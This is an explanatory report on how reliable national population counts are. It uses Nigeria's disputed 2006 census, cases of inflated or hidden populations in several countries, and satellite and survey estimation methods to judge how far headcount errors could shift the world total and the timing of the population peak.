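Obono and Omoluabi monitored Nigeria's 2006 census for the European Union, which contributed €116 million to it. As precautions, the census commission used satellite images and forms that its scanners could tell from photocopies, took thumbprints, and moved senior staff away from their home states. It also left out questions on religion and ethnicity to lower the stakes.

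These precautions worked poorly where the commission ran short of money. Before the census, its staff divided the country into enumeration areas small enough for one team to cover. There had been 212,072 areas in 1991, and the commission expected about 350,000. Many of the staff drawing the boundaries went unpaid for months, and local governments housed and fed them. Some communities believed that more areas would bring more electoral wards. The staff overestimated the population of many places and ended up with 662,180 areas, which the commission had to regroup in the last few months.

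The commission had printed enough census forms, but by the third day several states reported shortages. Four governors sent private jets to the capital to collect more, and officials in several states photocopied forms until the president told them to stop. Police arrested a local census official who had allegedly sold forms for a million naira. After the count, states returned more than a million unused forms, which suggests that local officials had hoarded them.

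The most telling evidence is household size. The 2006 census form had room for eight people. In Nigerian surveys, about 5 per cent of households have exactly eight members, but in the census samples that Obono and Omoluabi report, the share reached 67 per cent in Katsina state, in the North, and 100 per cent in some areas of Ogun state, in the South. In the 2005 trial census, the average household had 6.2 members, compared with 5.1 in surveys. If the number of households was right, this alone would make a count 22 per cent too high. The commission's demographers have a method for correcting the pattern, so the error left in the published total is probably smaller.

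### Lagos and Kano

Nigeria's 2006 census put Kano state, in the North, at 9.4 million people and Lagos state, in the South, at 9.0 million. The governor of Lagos, Bola Tinubu, demanded a recount and, according to PRB, said that a parallel count by the state had found more than 17.5 million. The census commission's chairman replied that a state publishing its own census was breaking the constitution.

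Both figures for Lagos are hard to believe. In 1991 Lagos had 5.73 million people and Kano 5.81 million. The official figures imply that Lagos then grew by 3.2 per cent a year, the same rate as Nigeria as a whole, although it is the country's largest commercial centre and attracts migrants from everywhere. Growth to 17.5 million would have required about 8 per cent a year for more than fourteen years. The true number is probably between the two. If Lagos had 17.5 million people and the census was right about every other state, Nigeria would have had 6 per cent more people than the census found.

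The money at stake was smaller than the dispute suggests. A column on the dispute, *POPULATION* (2007), reports that Lagos received 5.1 billion naira in one federal distribution and Kano 5.0 billion, although Lagos officially had fewer people. Rivers state, an oil producer, received 11.5 billion. Nigeria's revenue-sharing act, as published by PLAC (1982), first sets aside 13 per cent of revenue from natural resources for the areas that produce it. According to BusinessDay, states then divide 40 per cent of their part of the rest equally and 30 per cent by population. The remaining 30 per cent depends on land area, social development and the state's own efforts to raise revenue.

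Under this formula, a state of average size that claims 30 per cent more people gets only about 9 per cent more money. Part of each state's income from value added tax also depends on population, but a recent reform cut population's weight from 30 to 20 per cent, according to Creamer Media's *From VAT to income tax* (2025). The reform has slightly weakened the incentive to inflate, but seats, government jobs and prestige still depend on population figures.

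### The chairman's exit and the missing census

In 2013 Festus Odimegwu, then chairman of Nigeria's National Population Commission, said that no Nigerian census since 1816, including the 2006 one, had been credible, and claimed to have evidence from scholars (ICIR, *Jonathan Queries Festus Odimegwu, NPC Chairman*). Rabiu Kwankwaso, the governor of Kano, whose state was the most populous in the 2006 census, called Odimegwu's appointment a mistake. The president formally demanded an explanation. A northern lobby group asked the government not to let Odimegwu run the next census (The Eagle Online).

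Odimegwu officially resigned in October 2013, but Channels TV's *Odimegwu resigns appointment as NPC chairman* (2013) reports that the government had suspended him on 27 August for mismanagement and "reckless utterances". TheWill's *Kwankwaso wins FG suspends queries Festus Odimegwu* also reported the suspension at first, then quoted an unnamed official who denied it. Odimegwu's remarks are weak evidence about the size of the error because the reports of them include no figures. The reaction to them is better evidence of the risk an official takes by questioning a census that suits powerful states.

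Nigeria has repeatedly postponed its next census since 2006. The commission planned one for 2016, but said in December 2015 that this was unrealistic because preparation takes at least two years (PRNigeria's *2016 population census not realistic* (2015)). The government later set a date of 29 March 2023, moved it to May, and then, a few days before the count, left the census to the next administration, according to Development Diaries' *Again, Nigeria Postpones First Census Since 2006* (2023). allAfrica's *Nigeria Hits 20 Years Without Census* (2026) reports that the commission had by then spent nearly 200 billion naira, partly on more than 760,000 digital devices.

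Only Nigeria's president can set a census date, and since 2023 that has been Bola Tinubu, the former governor who rejected the Lagos figure. In April 2025 Tinubu gave a committee three weeks to produce an interim report. Four months later there was still no firm timeline (Ibitoye 2025, *Two decades, no headcount*). The proposed 2026 budget has 12.8 billion naira for the commission, less than 2 per cent of the 800 billion that the previous government had approved for the census. A project to modernise the commission's maps started in April 2026 and should take eighteen months (WorldPop 2026, *Mapping Nigeria's Future*).

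Money and insecurity explain much of the delay, and a count shortly before the 2027 elections would look partisan. But the old disputes continue. In August 2026 the chairman of an association of northern Christians asked the government to put religion back on the census form (Hassan-Wuyo, *Religious population claims*, 2026). Kwankwaso now also wants a credible census (News Central, *Kwankwaso Demands Credible National Census*, 2026).

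### Pakistan, Kenya and Nagaland

In Pakistan, population has a weight of 82 per cent in the formula that divides federal money among the four provinces, compared with 30 per cent in the formula for Nigeria's states. Population also determines how seats in parliament are divided. The 2017 census put Karachi, the largest city, at 16.0 million people including its outskirts, and local parties said the true number was much higher. Undercounting Karachi would give the rural part of its province, Sindh, a larger share of the province's seats. The 2023 census found 20.4 million, which implies growth of about 4 per cent a year, so either the first count was too low or the second was too high.

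Balochistan, Pakistan's poorest province, shows the opposite problem. During the 2023 count its running total passed 20 million, but the official result was 14.9 million. The difference was over 2 per cent of the national total of 241 million. Officials evidently judged that a large part of the running total was false, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether they removed too much or too little.

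Kenya's 1999 census counted 0.96 million people in the north-east, on the Somali border, and its 2009 census counted 2.31 million, which implies growth of 9 per cent a year. The government rejected the 2009 results for eight northern districts, five of them in this region. Inflated counts are only one possible explanation, since the 1999 census may have missed many nomadic herders and some Somali refugees may have passed as Kenyans. The 2019 census counted 2.49 million people in the region's three counties, but its count for one of them, Mandera, was 15 per cent lower than in 2009. In 2025 the High Court annulled the 2019 results for the three counties and ordered a new count.

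If the population of Kenya's north-east had grown by 3 per cent a year from 1999, it would have been about 1.3 million in 2009. That year's census counted about 1 million more, a difference equal to 2.6 per cent of the national total.

In Nagaland, a small state in north-east India, the census counted 0.77 million people in 1981, 1.21 million in 1991 and 1.99 million in 2001. The 2011 census, after much stricter checks, counted 1.98 million. Steady growth from 1981 to 2011 would have produced about 1.45 million people in 2001, so that year's count was about 37 per cent too high, or more if the 2011 figure was still inflated. The economists Ankush Agrawal and Vikas Kumar attribute the inflation largely to communities competing for seats in the state assembly and for public money. The excess of roughly half a million people was only 0.05 per cent of India's population.

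### Reasons to hide people

Under China's one-child policy, which ended in 2015, parents could face heavy fines for an unauthorised birth, and local officials could lose promotions. Both had reason to leave children out of the records. John Kennedy and Shi Yaojiang compared the number of children recorded as born in 1990 with the number of 20-year-olds in the 2010 census. The census figure was about 4 million higher, and the additional people included about a million more women than men. Many families had hidden daughters for years. In 2015 the government acknowledged that some 13 million people, about 1 per cent of the population, had no household registration.

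Hidden children tend to appear in official records when they need schooling, work or a marriage certificate, so the undercount shrinks as a generation ages. It mainly makes the number of recent births look too low.

Yi Fuxian, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and a long-standing critic of the one-child policy, believes China's official population total is too high. Yi estimates the 2020 population at about 1.28 billion, compared with 1.41 billion in the census, and argues that local governments invent children to get money for schools and other services. In one of Yi's examples, the city of Jieshou received more than 10 million yuan in extra funding by reporting 51,586 primary school pupils in 2012 when it had only 36,234.

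The Jieshou case shows that the motive to inflate counts is real, but school rolls are separate from the census. For the census total to include 130 million people who do not exist, local officials across the country would have had to invent people of many ages and keep them consistent from one census to the next. Yi's claim is therefore possible but far less well supported than the padding of school rolls.

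Local leaders may also want a small population because it makes their region look richer. Suppose a province produces 1.2 trillion yuan a year and has 12 million residents, of whom 2 million are migrants registered elsewhere. Output per head is 100,000 yuan if officials count everyone and 120,000 if they count only registered residents. Many Chinese provinces used the registered count for years, which made the coastal ones look richer. This distorts comparisons between provinces but does not change the national population total as long as the migrants' home provinces count them.

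### Population thresholds in Brazil

The Brazilian federal government distributes a large fund among municipalities by population bracket. A municipality moves from a weight of 0.6 to 0.8 when its population reaches 10,189, so one extra resident can raise its transfer by a third. Higher thresholds include 13,585 and 16,981.

Such thresholds allow a simple statistical test. If nobody manipulates the figures, about as many municipalities should be slightly below a threshold as slightly above it. Of 100 municipalities within 200 people of a threshold, about 50 should be above it, give or take 5, so 70 above it would be very unlikely by chance.

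The economist Stephan Litschig found this kind of bunching in the population estimates that determined the transfers in the early 1990s, and Leonardo Monasterio of the research institute Ipea later found an excess of municipalities just above the thresholds. This is stronger evidence than a suspicious growth rate, because there is no reason to expect births and migration to follow the brackets of a federal fund. Some of the added residents may be real, because a mayor whose town falls 50 people short of a threshold has a stronger reason to look for households that the census missed than a mayor whose town is far from one.

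The test detects manipulation very well, but only where a small change in population brings a benefit. If 500 municipalities each gained 300 people in this way, Brazil's total would rise by 150,000, or less than 0.1 per cent. This is far less than the 8 million people IBGE added in 2022 for homes that gave no interview.

### From local counts to the national total

The motive to distort counts is well documented in these countries, and so are many local distortions. The net effect on a national total is much harder to measure, because the same census that includes invented people also misses real ones. If a census finds 92 per cent of the population and officials then add 10 per cent to every count, the published total is about 101 per cent of the true figure, even though there was fraud in every district.

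Nigeria's 2006 census may have overstated the population. If the 1991 count was accurate and the population then grew by 2.7 per cent a year, the country had about 131 million people in 2006, and the published figure of 140.4 million was 7 or 8 per cent too high. But if the 1991 census missed 7 per cent of the population, an ordinary error for a poor country, the same growth rate gives 140 million. According to PRB, outside estimates before the 2006 count ranged from 120 to 150 million, and demographers considered the result plausible.

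The padded households do not resolve the question either, because nobody has published how much of the padding the commission removed. A post-enumeration survey could have helped only if its staff had checked whether the people counted were real. Narrowing the range therefore requires evidence that local officials did not help produce, such as satellite images of buildings.

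## Satellite, survey and administrative checks on national totals

Demographers can estimate a population without a census by multiplying the area of inhabited land by the number of people per hectare. They measure the area from satellite images and estimate the density from surveys that count every household in a sample of small areas. Local officials have much less influence on the result than on a census. But the errors are large, so the method can rule out only official figures that are very wrong.

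### From buildings to people

Suppose satellite images of a region show 200 hectares of dense town and 1,000 hectares of villages. Surveyors visit random samples of both and find 250 people per hectare in the town and 80 in the villages. The estimated population is

200 × 250 + 1,000 × 80 = 130,000.

An error in either input carries through to the estimate. If trees hide a tenth of the village land, the estimate is 8,000 people, or 6 per cent, too low. If every household claims 10 per cent more members than it has, the estimate is 10 per cent too high.

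Statisticians call this "bottom-up" estimation, and they call the count in the sample areas a microcensus. Weber, Seaman and colleagues (2018) tried it in the states of Kano and Kaduna in *Census-independent population mapping in northern Nigeria*. The inputs have improved since then, according to Tatem, Boo and colleagues (2026) in *Advances in small area population estimation*. Maps of individual buildings now cover nearly the whole world, some with yearly updates, and statisticians can use household lists from surveys or health campaigns instead of paying for a special count.

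### Nigeria from 1,141 sample areas

Leasure, Jochem and colleagues (2020), in *National population mapping from sparse survey data*, estimated Nigeria's population using counts that eHealth Africa made in 2016 and 2017. The counts covered 1,141 areas of about 3 hectares each, randomly sampled within 15 of the country's 37 states (counting the capital territory as a state). A map made from satellite images, most of them from 2013 or 2014, showed the settled land and classed it as rural, non-residential or one of several kinds of urban land.

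For each area i, the model is:

N(i) ~ Poisson(D(i) × A(i))

ln D(i) ~ Normal(m(i), σ)

m(i) = α + Σ β(k) × x(k, i)

N(i) is the number of people, A(i) the settled land in hectares and D(i) the number of people per hectare. The Poisson distribution describes the random scatter of a count around its average. m(i) is the expected density on a logarithmic scale, and σ is the typical departure from it. α is the average for that type of settlement in that local government area. The x values are six other features known for the whole country, such as household size and the number of schools nearby, and each β is the effect of one of them. In areas that surveyors had not visited, the model estimates α mainly from data for the rest of the state or, failing that, for other states in the region. The UN's fertility model uses data from other countries in much the same way.

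The estimate is 179.9 million people, with a 95 per cent interval from 160.4 to 207.6 million. The UN's figure for the start of 2017 is about 193 million, assuming steady growth between the World Bank's figure for 2006 and the UN's for 2024. The estimate is 7 per cent lower, but the UN's figure is well inside the interval.

Predictions for single places were poor, with an average error of 43 per cent when Leasure and colleagues left areas out of the model and then predicted their densities. These errors partly cancel in a national total, as country errors do in the world total, but not fully, because errors for places in the same state, or of the same type, tend to be in the same direction.

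| State | Estimate (millions) | 95% interval (millions) | Surveyed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kano | 13.7 | 11.8 to 16.1 | yes |
| Lagos | 9.4 | 7.2 to 13.1 | yes |
| Ogun | 9.4 | 6.3 to 14.3 | no |
| Borno | 5.6 | 2.7 to 11.0 | no |

The model's estimate for Kano is 46 per cent above the state's 2006 census count, a larger increase than ten years of ordinary growth would produce. Its estimate for Lagos is only 4 per cent above the 2006 count. These figures do not support the common suspicion that the census inflated the North at the expense of Lagos. However, the model has probably put Lagos too low, because so small an increase is hard to believe for the country's commercial centre.

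The national estimate may also be too low. The model assumes that nobody lives on non-residential land, although later surveys found workers' housing and slums there. It also assumes that surveyors missed nobody. The images were also about three years older than the surveys. If all the growth in those years took place on newly built land, the estimate is about 8 per cent too low, and correcting for this would give 194 million, almost exactly the UN's figure.

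However, when Leasure and colleagues tested the model by leaving out whole states, its predictions for those states were about 11 per cent too high on average. Twenty-two states had no survey. The study is therefore consistent with the UN's figure, but about equally consistent with one 15 per cent lower.

Maps of individual buildings seem to reduce the error. Boo, Darin and colleagues modelled people per hectare of building, instead of per hectare of settled land, in *High-resolution population estimation using household survey data and building footprints* (2022). They used 926 sample areas in five western provinces of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the average error for areas left out of the model was 29 per cent. The map showed no buildings in 14 of the areas, though people lived there. In others, cloud and smoke, presumably from farmers burning fields, hid some houses. The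 results for whole provinces can't be checked against a recent census, because the country's last one was in 1984.

### Maps scaled to the census

Most population maps of the world work the other way round, from the top down. Their makers start with an official total for each district and spread it over small squares of land:

people in a square = district total × (weight of the square ÷ sum of the weights in the district)

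The weight may depend on buildings, roads, night-time lights or land use. Suppose a district has an official population of 100,000 and three villages with 10, 20 and 70 hectares of buildings. Weighting by building area puts 10,000, 20,000 and 70,000 people in them. If only 80,000 people live in the district, split in the same proportions, the map shows 25 per cent too many people in every village but still adds up to the official total.

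Comparing such a map with the census or the UN's total is therefore circular, because the map's makers used that total to produce it. Several of the best-known maps also come in a version adjusted to match the UN's national figures. Weber and colleagues describe the problem in earlier studies that used satellite images, where census counts were used both to fit the model and to constrain its results.

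These maps add information about where people live, but they often disagree. Meta, the owner of Facebook, and WorldPop, a research group at the University of Southampton, both mapped the Nigerian city of Bauchi. Meta's map shows 127,000 children under five and WorldPop's shows 254,000, according to Oks in *A lot of population numbers are fake*.

Bottom-up estimates can also depend on the census, though less directly. One of the six features in Leasure and colleagues' model is WorldPop's map, which starts from projected census results. They rescaled it so that only the differences between places count, which means that inflating every place's census count by 20 per cent would not change the rescaled values. A place one standard deviation above the map's average also has a predicted density only about 1 per cent higher. Uneven inflation could still affect the estimate, mostly in dense cities,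 which are many standard deviations above the average.

Errors can also enter through the choice of sample areas. National household surveys usually pick places with a probability proportional to their recorded population, so crowded places are overrepresented. Statisticians can correct for this with weights, but wrong population figures give wrong weights. Boo and colleagues had to make this correction in half of their survey work, and found that some of the population figures used for the sampling were clearly wrong.

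### People resettled for dams

Counts of people who had to move for new dams offer a check on the maps that does not depend on a census. Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025), in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, compared such counts with five world maps. They used 307 reservoirs in 35 countries, finished since 1980, where the national dam authority had reported how many people it resettled. For each reservoir, they added up the people whom each map placed in the flooded area five to nine years before the dam was finished. They then raised the result by 23 per cent, because the outlines of the reservoirs were too small on average. The measure was

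bias = 100 × (people on the map − people resettled) ÷ people resettled

with both numbers summed over all reservoirs.

| Map | Bias |
|---|---|
| WorldPop | −53% |
| GWP (Gridded Population of the World) | −65% |
| GRUMP (Global Rural-Urban Mapping Project) | −67% |
| LandScan | −68% |
| GHS-POP (European Commission) | −84% |

All five maps had far too few people in the valleys. Láng-Ritter and colleagues concluded that the cause was probably the census data the maps share, and asked whether the UN's world total might miss a significant part of the population. Newspapers then reported that there could be billions more people than thought.

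Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026), in *Billions uncounted?*, calculate that the result, taken literally, would mean 1 to 2.6 billion uncounted rural residents. Even that is a mild reading, because an 80 per cent undercount in the 2010 figure of 3.24 billion rural residents would put the true number at about 16 billion.

People missing from the valleys can still be counted elsewhere on the map. Suppose a district has 10,000 people, 1,000 of them in a valley that later becomes a lake. A map based on recent images shows water there and spreads all 10,000 people over the rest of the district, so it misses everyone in the valley but still gives the correct district total. In *Reply to: Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, Uhl, Thomson and colleagues (2025) argue that treating the valley error as an undercount confuses misplaced data with missing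 data. They estimate that reservoirs cause such misplacement for less than 2 per cent of the world's rural population. According to WorldPop's *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation*, the differences between the datasets largely disappear once the comparison includes the land within five kilometres of the reservoirs. Although these critics made several of the maps and have an interest in defending them, this does not affect whether their argument is valid.

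The lake cannot explain the whole shortfall, because GWP spreads each district's census count evenly over its land without looking for buildings. Valleys tend to be more crowded than the hills around them, so this method can undercount them even when the census is perfectly accurate. If a district averages 50 people per square kilometre and its valley floor has 150, GWP's figure for the valley will be 67 per cent too low, close to the −65 per cent reported for GWP.

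The choice of reservoirs probably also made the bias look larger. Only 4 per cent of the dams in the international register have a resettlement figure, and authorities are more likely to report one where many people had to move.

Koebe and colleagues raise other objections of varying weight:

- Some residents left long before the map year. For one German reservoir, the authorities bought the land soon after the project began, almost 30 years before it was finished. Láng-Ritter and colleagues did test an earlier map year, 10 to 14 years before completion, and got similar results.
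- Small numbers make percentages look dramatic. About 13 people lived at another German site, so a map with 8 people there is 38 per cent too low. This matters for Germany's figure, which rests on three dams, and hardly at all for the overall bias, which is based on sums.
- China has 203 of the 307 reservoirs. Without them, the bias of GRUMP improves from −67 to −12 per cent and that of WorldPop worsens from −53 to −71 per cent, so the ranking of the maps is unstable.

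The maps also seem to be getting better. WorldPop's bias shrank from about −80 per cent for 2000 to −32 per cent for 2010, the last year with data. Satellite images improved that much in ten years, but a census that missed most rural people is unlikely to have done so.

Population maps also misplace people where the census is good. *Scaling and Population Loss in Mexican Urban Centres* (2025) reports that GHS-POP puts too many people in the centres of Mexican cities and too few on the outskirts.

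Láng-Ritter and colleagues have shown that the population maps are a poor guide to how many people live in a particular valley, which matters for planning clinics or flood defences. Their comparison cannot show whether a national total is too low or too high. Second counts are used to check that, and they usually show that a census missed a few per cent of the population.

### Papua New Guinea: 9.4, 17, 11.8 or 10.2 million

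In Papua New Guinea, a model based partly on satellite images gave almost twice the official population. The government put the 2022 population at 9.4 million, which it had extrapolated from the 2000 census because it did not trust its 2011 count. In December 2022, *The Australian* newspaper reported that the model, from a leaked study for the UN Population Fund (UNFPA), put the population at 17 million.

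Prime Minister James Marape suggested that Papua New Guinea's population was between 9 and 11 million and admitted that he did not know the exact number, according to International IDEA's *Population mystery raises governance questions* (2022). The government then barred the study's release. A population of 17 million would have moved the country from the lower-middle-income group to the low-income group.

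An analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives several reasons to doubt the 17 million. Satellite methods work badly in a country where 92 of 96 districts are rural, and any household sizes taken from the 2011 census would be unreliable. The figure also implies that the population had grown by 5.5 per cent a year since the 2000 census, which counted 5.19 million. No country grows that fast from births alone. At a more plausible 3 per cent, the population in 2000 would have been 8.9 million, and the census would have missed about 40 per cent of it.

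The objection that forest hides houses from satellites is weaker than it looks, because hidden houses make a population estimate too low unless the model corrects for them. An estimate that is far too high more likely comes from a correction that adds too many hidden houses, or from assuming too many people per house. Outsiders cannot check this while the study is secret.

Other estimates were much lower. Researchers Bryant Allen and Mike Bourke applied plausible growth rates to the 2000 census and put Papua New Guinea's 2020 population at 8.8 to 9.6 million (Joku 2024, *Papua New Guinea head count begins amid census preparation concerns*). Any undercount in that census would carry over into their estimate.

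Nnanatu, Bonnie and colleagues (2025), working with the country's statistical office and UNFPA, estimated the population at 11.78 million in *Estimating small area population from health intervention campaign surveys*. Their population counts came from surveys for distributing mosquito nets against malaria. Their model first predicts how many buildings each small census area has, including those hidden by trees, and then uses that to predict the number of people. In simulations with known populations, this two-step model cut the error by 32 to 73 per cent compared with a one-step model.

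In September 2023 the National Statistical Office published its *Population Projections 2024-2050* (2023) jointly with UNFPA. The report starts from the modelled 11.78 million for 2021, a quarter more than the government's earlier figure, and projects that the population will reach 20 million by 2045. Oks is therefore not quite right that the UN shelved the leaked study in 2023 and accepted the government's figure.

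The 2024 census counted 10,185,363 people, according to the National Statistical Office's *2024 National Population Census Final Figures* (2025). That is 19 per cent fewer than the total of about 12.6 million implied by the 2023 projections for that year.

RNZ's *Papua New Guinea's population surpasses 10 million, census data reveals* (2025) reports that counting for the country's census ran from June to October, more than three months past the deadline, and that a local academic said the census did not meet UN standards. The form had only six questions, which probably made counting easier, but without questions on births or migration, demographers have less to check the total against.

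The sex ratio also suggests that the census missed people. Enumerators counted 110 males for every 100 females, whereas about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls and men usually die younger. If the true ratio was 105 and the census found every male, it missed about 230,000 women and girls, or 2 per cent of the population. It probably missed some men and boys as well.

UNFPA nevertheless accepted the result in *10 million Population confirmed for Papua New Guinea* (2025). The statistical office has since published figures down to ward level with the same national total, according to Dumavi's *NSO Releases 2024 Provincial Census Figures Report* (2026).

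The leaked estimate of 17 million is almost certainly wrong, because Papua New Guinea's census would have to have missed more than 40 per cent of the population. The estimate of 11.78 million would require an undercount of 19 per cent, which is high, but South Africa's 2022 census missed 31 per cent. If Papua New Guinea's census missed 10 per cent, the true population in 2024 was about 11.3 million.

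The 95 per cent interval around 11.78 million, from 11.64 to 12.03 million, is far too narrow to reflect this uncertainty. It covers only errors the model can measure, such as the scatter between places. If families had exaggerated their size by 10 per cent to get more nets, the whole interval would shift up by 10 per cent, and the model's results would not show the error.

### The "missing Nigerians"

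Some sceptics think Nigeria has 170 to 180 million people instead of the official 220 to 230 million. They point to disputes over its censuses and argue that too few Nigerians appear in other records. Oks mentions low voter turnout, few registrations for identity numbers and mobile phones, and a surprisingly fast fall in fertility, but considers none of this conclusive.

Voter turnout in Nigeria is usually between 20 and the low 30s per cent, compared with 50 to 70 per cent in Ghana, Cameroon and Burkina Faso. Population size does not affect turnout measured as a share of registered voters. An inflated population estimate does lower turnout measured as a share of all adults, but not by enough to explain the gap. If turnout is 30 per cent with an official population of 230 million, it would be 39 per cent with 175 million. For turnout to reach 55 per cent, the population would have to be about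 125 million, which is less than the 2006 census counted. Most of the gap must therefore have other causes, such as distrust of elections or violence.

Nigeria's government had issued identity numbers to about 104 million people by the end of 2023, which implies a population of at least roughly 100 million, assuming few duplicates. The total registered is 46 per cent of the UN's population figure for that year and 59 per cent of a lower figure of 175 million, and either share would be plausible for a scheme that was still growing. Coverage ranges from 21 per cent of the official population in Ebonyi, in the South, to 78 per cent in Kaduna, in the North. This does not fit the idea that northern states have the most invented people, and is better explained by differences in how easily people can register.

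Mobile phone subscriptions are even harder to interpret. The number of active lines fell from about 219 million to 154 million in 2024, after the regulator made owners link each line to an identity number. Many Nigerians have two to four lines and small children have none, so the number of lines cannot be converted into a population estimate without knowing the average number of lines per owner.

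Nigeria's fertility rate comes mainly from surveys of women and does not depend on the size of the population, so its fall is not evidence about the headcount.

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from mosquito net campaigns in five Nigerian states. The Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for nets, has published household counts from these campaigns, and they were well above the official figures in every state except Bauchi. These counts are more direct evidence than phone lines because registration teams visit households and ask how many people live there.

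Families have a reason to exaggerate their size, however, since the campaigns aim to provide one net for every 1.8 people. A family of five that claims to be six raises its count by 20 per cent. The campaigns usually limit each household to three or four nets, which removes the incentive for families of more than about seven, and a second team checks some households. Tatem and colleagues warn that net campaign data are prone to omitted or duplicated households as well as inflated household sizes. Five states are also too few to judge the national total, especially if the official figures put some people in the wrong state.

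Leasure and colleagues' estimate of 179.9 million describes Nigeria around 2017. If the population has since grown at the 2.5 per cent a year that the UN's series implies, it was about 217 million in 2024, with an interval from 193 to 250 million. That range includes both the UN's 232.7 million and the figure of about 199 million that would follow if officials had inflated the 2006 census by 10 per cent. Even with growth of only 2 per cent a year, the lower end of the interval is 186 million. The sceptics' figure of 170 to 180 million in 2024 would therefore require almost no growth since 2017, or an error in the surveys or the satellite map larger than the model allows for.

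## How far headcount errors could move the world total and the peak

If Nigeria had 50 million fewer people than the UN estimates, as some sceptics think, the UN's world total would be about 0.6 per cent too high. The combined effect of many smaller errors is harder to judge, because some of them cancel out.

### Combining national errors

Take ten countries with 100 million people each, and suppose each figure has a typical error of 10 per cent, or 10 million people. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the sum is √10 × 10 = 32 million, which is 0.4 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion. If all ten errors point the same way, they add up to 100 million, or 1.2 per cent. For anything in between, the typical error in the sum is

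σ × √(n + n(n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of countries, σ the typical error in each and r the correlation between any two. With a correlation of 0.2, the ten countries give 53 million. Nigeria's disputed 50 million would therefore be larger than the combined error of all ten countries if those errors were independent.

The same calculation can include the rest of the world. The percentages below are guesses, set near the average error of 2 to 3 per cent that the National Research Council found in starting populations. India's is higher than China's because India last completed a census in 2011.

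| | Population (millions) | Assumed error | Independent errors (millions) | All in one direction (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,450 | 3% | 44 | 44 |
| China | 1,420 | 2% | 28 | 28 |
| Ten countries of 100 million | 1,000 | 10% each | 32 | 100 |
| Everyone else, as 40 equal countries | 4,330 | 3% each | 21 | 130 |
| World | 8,200 | | 64 (0.8%) | 302 (3.7%) |

On these assumptions, halving India's error would cut the error in the world total from 64 million to 52 million, while halving the errors in all ten badly measured countries would cut it only to 58 million.

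Errors in national population estimates are probably not fully independent. Nobody has measured the error in most censuses, so the UN Population Division predicts it with a single model. If that model overstates the undercount by one percentage point in countries with a combined 4 billion people, the errors all run in the same direction and make the world total 40 million too high.

### What officials say about the margin

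UN officials have mostly discussed the margin of error when the world passed a round number. In 2011 the UN named 31 October as the day of 7 billion. In the BBC's *Are there really seven billion of us?*, Gerhard Heilig, the UN's head of population estimates, gave the margin as 1 to 2 per cent, as 56 million people either way, and as at least six months either way. These figures do not quite agree. Fifty-six million is 0.8 per cent of 7 billion, and the population was growing by nearly 80 million a year, so 1 to 2 per cent is about one to two years of growth, not six months.

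The officials were more cautious about the "Day of Eight Billion", 15 November 2022. John Wilmoth, then director of the UN Population Division, said "we do not pretend that that's the actual date" and put the uncertainty at a year or more either way, according to the Los Angeles Times' *World population will hit 8 billion in November, according to U.N. projections* (2022). A year's growth is about 70 million people, or 0.9 per cent of the world total. Patrick Gerland called the date "a crude approximation" in Scientific American's *The World Population Just Hit 8 Billion*, although the article adds that this may have been the UN's most reliable estimate so far. Nahmias, Sejersen and colleagues, writing as UN staff in *Today is the day when we are officially 8 billion people* (2022), said that nobody really knows the exact number, least of all in the poorer countries where growth is concentrated.

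The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Estimated at 8 Billion* says the world reached 8 billion people on 26 September 2023, ten months after the UN's date. The Bureau's estimate of the world total was therefore about 60 million lower than the UN's. This gap misses much of the uncertainty, since both agencies use many of the same censuses.

Other published margins of error are similar or somewhat wider. CPA Canada, an accountants' body, gives 2 per cent for the world and 0.3 per cent for Canada. IHME's forecasters put their estimate for 2017 within about 3 per cent either way. Even a rich country's estimate can be off by more than 1 per cent. Estimates put the United Kingdom's population at about 60 million until its 2001 census found closer to 59 million.

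A margin of 1 to 2 per cent is plausible because it lies between the 0.8 per cent and the 3.7 per cent in the table, as one would expect if national errors are partly correlated. But the UN officials did not give a probability for it, so it is unclear whether the true figure should fall within that margin two times in three or nineteen times in twenty.

### Height and date of the peak

Overstating the population by the same percentage in every country and at every age raises the whole projected curve by that percentage, so it changes the height of the peak but not its date. An error in fertility or in the age structure changes the shape of the curve, so it can also move the date.

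The toy world with three age groups (0 to 29, 30 to 59 and 60 to 89) shows the difference.

| Total population (billions) | 2024 | 2054 | 2084 | 2114 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertility 1.8 | 8.2 | 10.6 | **10.8** | 9.8 |
| 5 per cent fewer people at every age | 7.8 | 10.1 | **10.3** | 9.3 |
| Same total, but 200 million of the young are really aged 30 to 59 | 8.2 | **10.4** | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| Fertility 1.7 | 8.2 | **10.4** | 10.3 | 8.7 |

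All three changes lower the 2084 population to 10.3 billion. Removing 5 per cent of the people leaves the peak in 2084. The other two changes move it to 2054, because they reduce births relative to deaths.

In the toy world, the peak can only move in steps of 30 years, but the UN's figures allow a rough estimate for the real world. In the medium scenario, the population grows by about 0.6 billion between 2050 and 2084. If yearly growth falls in a straight line to zero over those 34 years, it starts at about 35 million and drops by roughly 1 million each year. An error that lowers growth in the 2080s by 1 million people a year therefore brings the peak forward by about one year.

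If the estimate of 232.7 million for Nigeria's population is 50 million too high, the error is 21 per cent, though satellite and survey evidence makes an error this large unlikely. The same proportional error in 2100 would reduce the projected 477 million to about 375 million. The gap of roughly 100 million would be 1 per cent of the world total, up from 0.6 per cent today, because Nigeria's share of the world population is growing. The error would have a much smaller effect on the date of the peak. If Nigeria is still adding 2 million people a year in 2084, a 21 per cent reduction would lower world growth by 0.4 million a year, and the peak would come about five months earlier.

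An error affecting many countries would matter more. Suppose the countries still growing in 2084 have 4 billion people and add 20 million a year, but each has 10 per cent fewer people than the UN estimates. The peak would then be 0.4 billion lower and come about two years earlier.

If the headcounts are right but world fertility from 2074 is 1.8 births per woman instead of 1.9, there would be 6 million fewer births a year, out of some 120 million. The peak would come about six years earlier and be less than 50 million lower. Headcount errors alone would move the date that far only if the UN were overstating the population of all the growing countries by about 30 per cent.

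Fertility errors also have a large effect on population size over a century. The demographer Tomáš Sobotka told Scientific American that relatively small adjustments to a fertility path can give a big country 100 million more people in 80 years. The entire disputed part of Nigeria's headcount would account for the same number by 2100. The UN has changed its projection for Nigeria in 2100 by about 400 million since its 2012 edition.

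### How a false headcount distorts the birth rate

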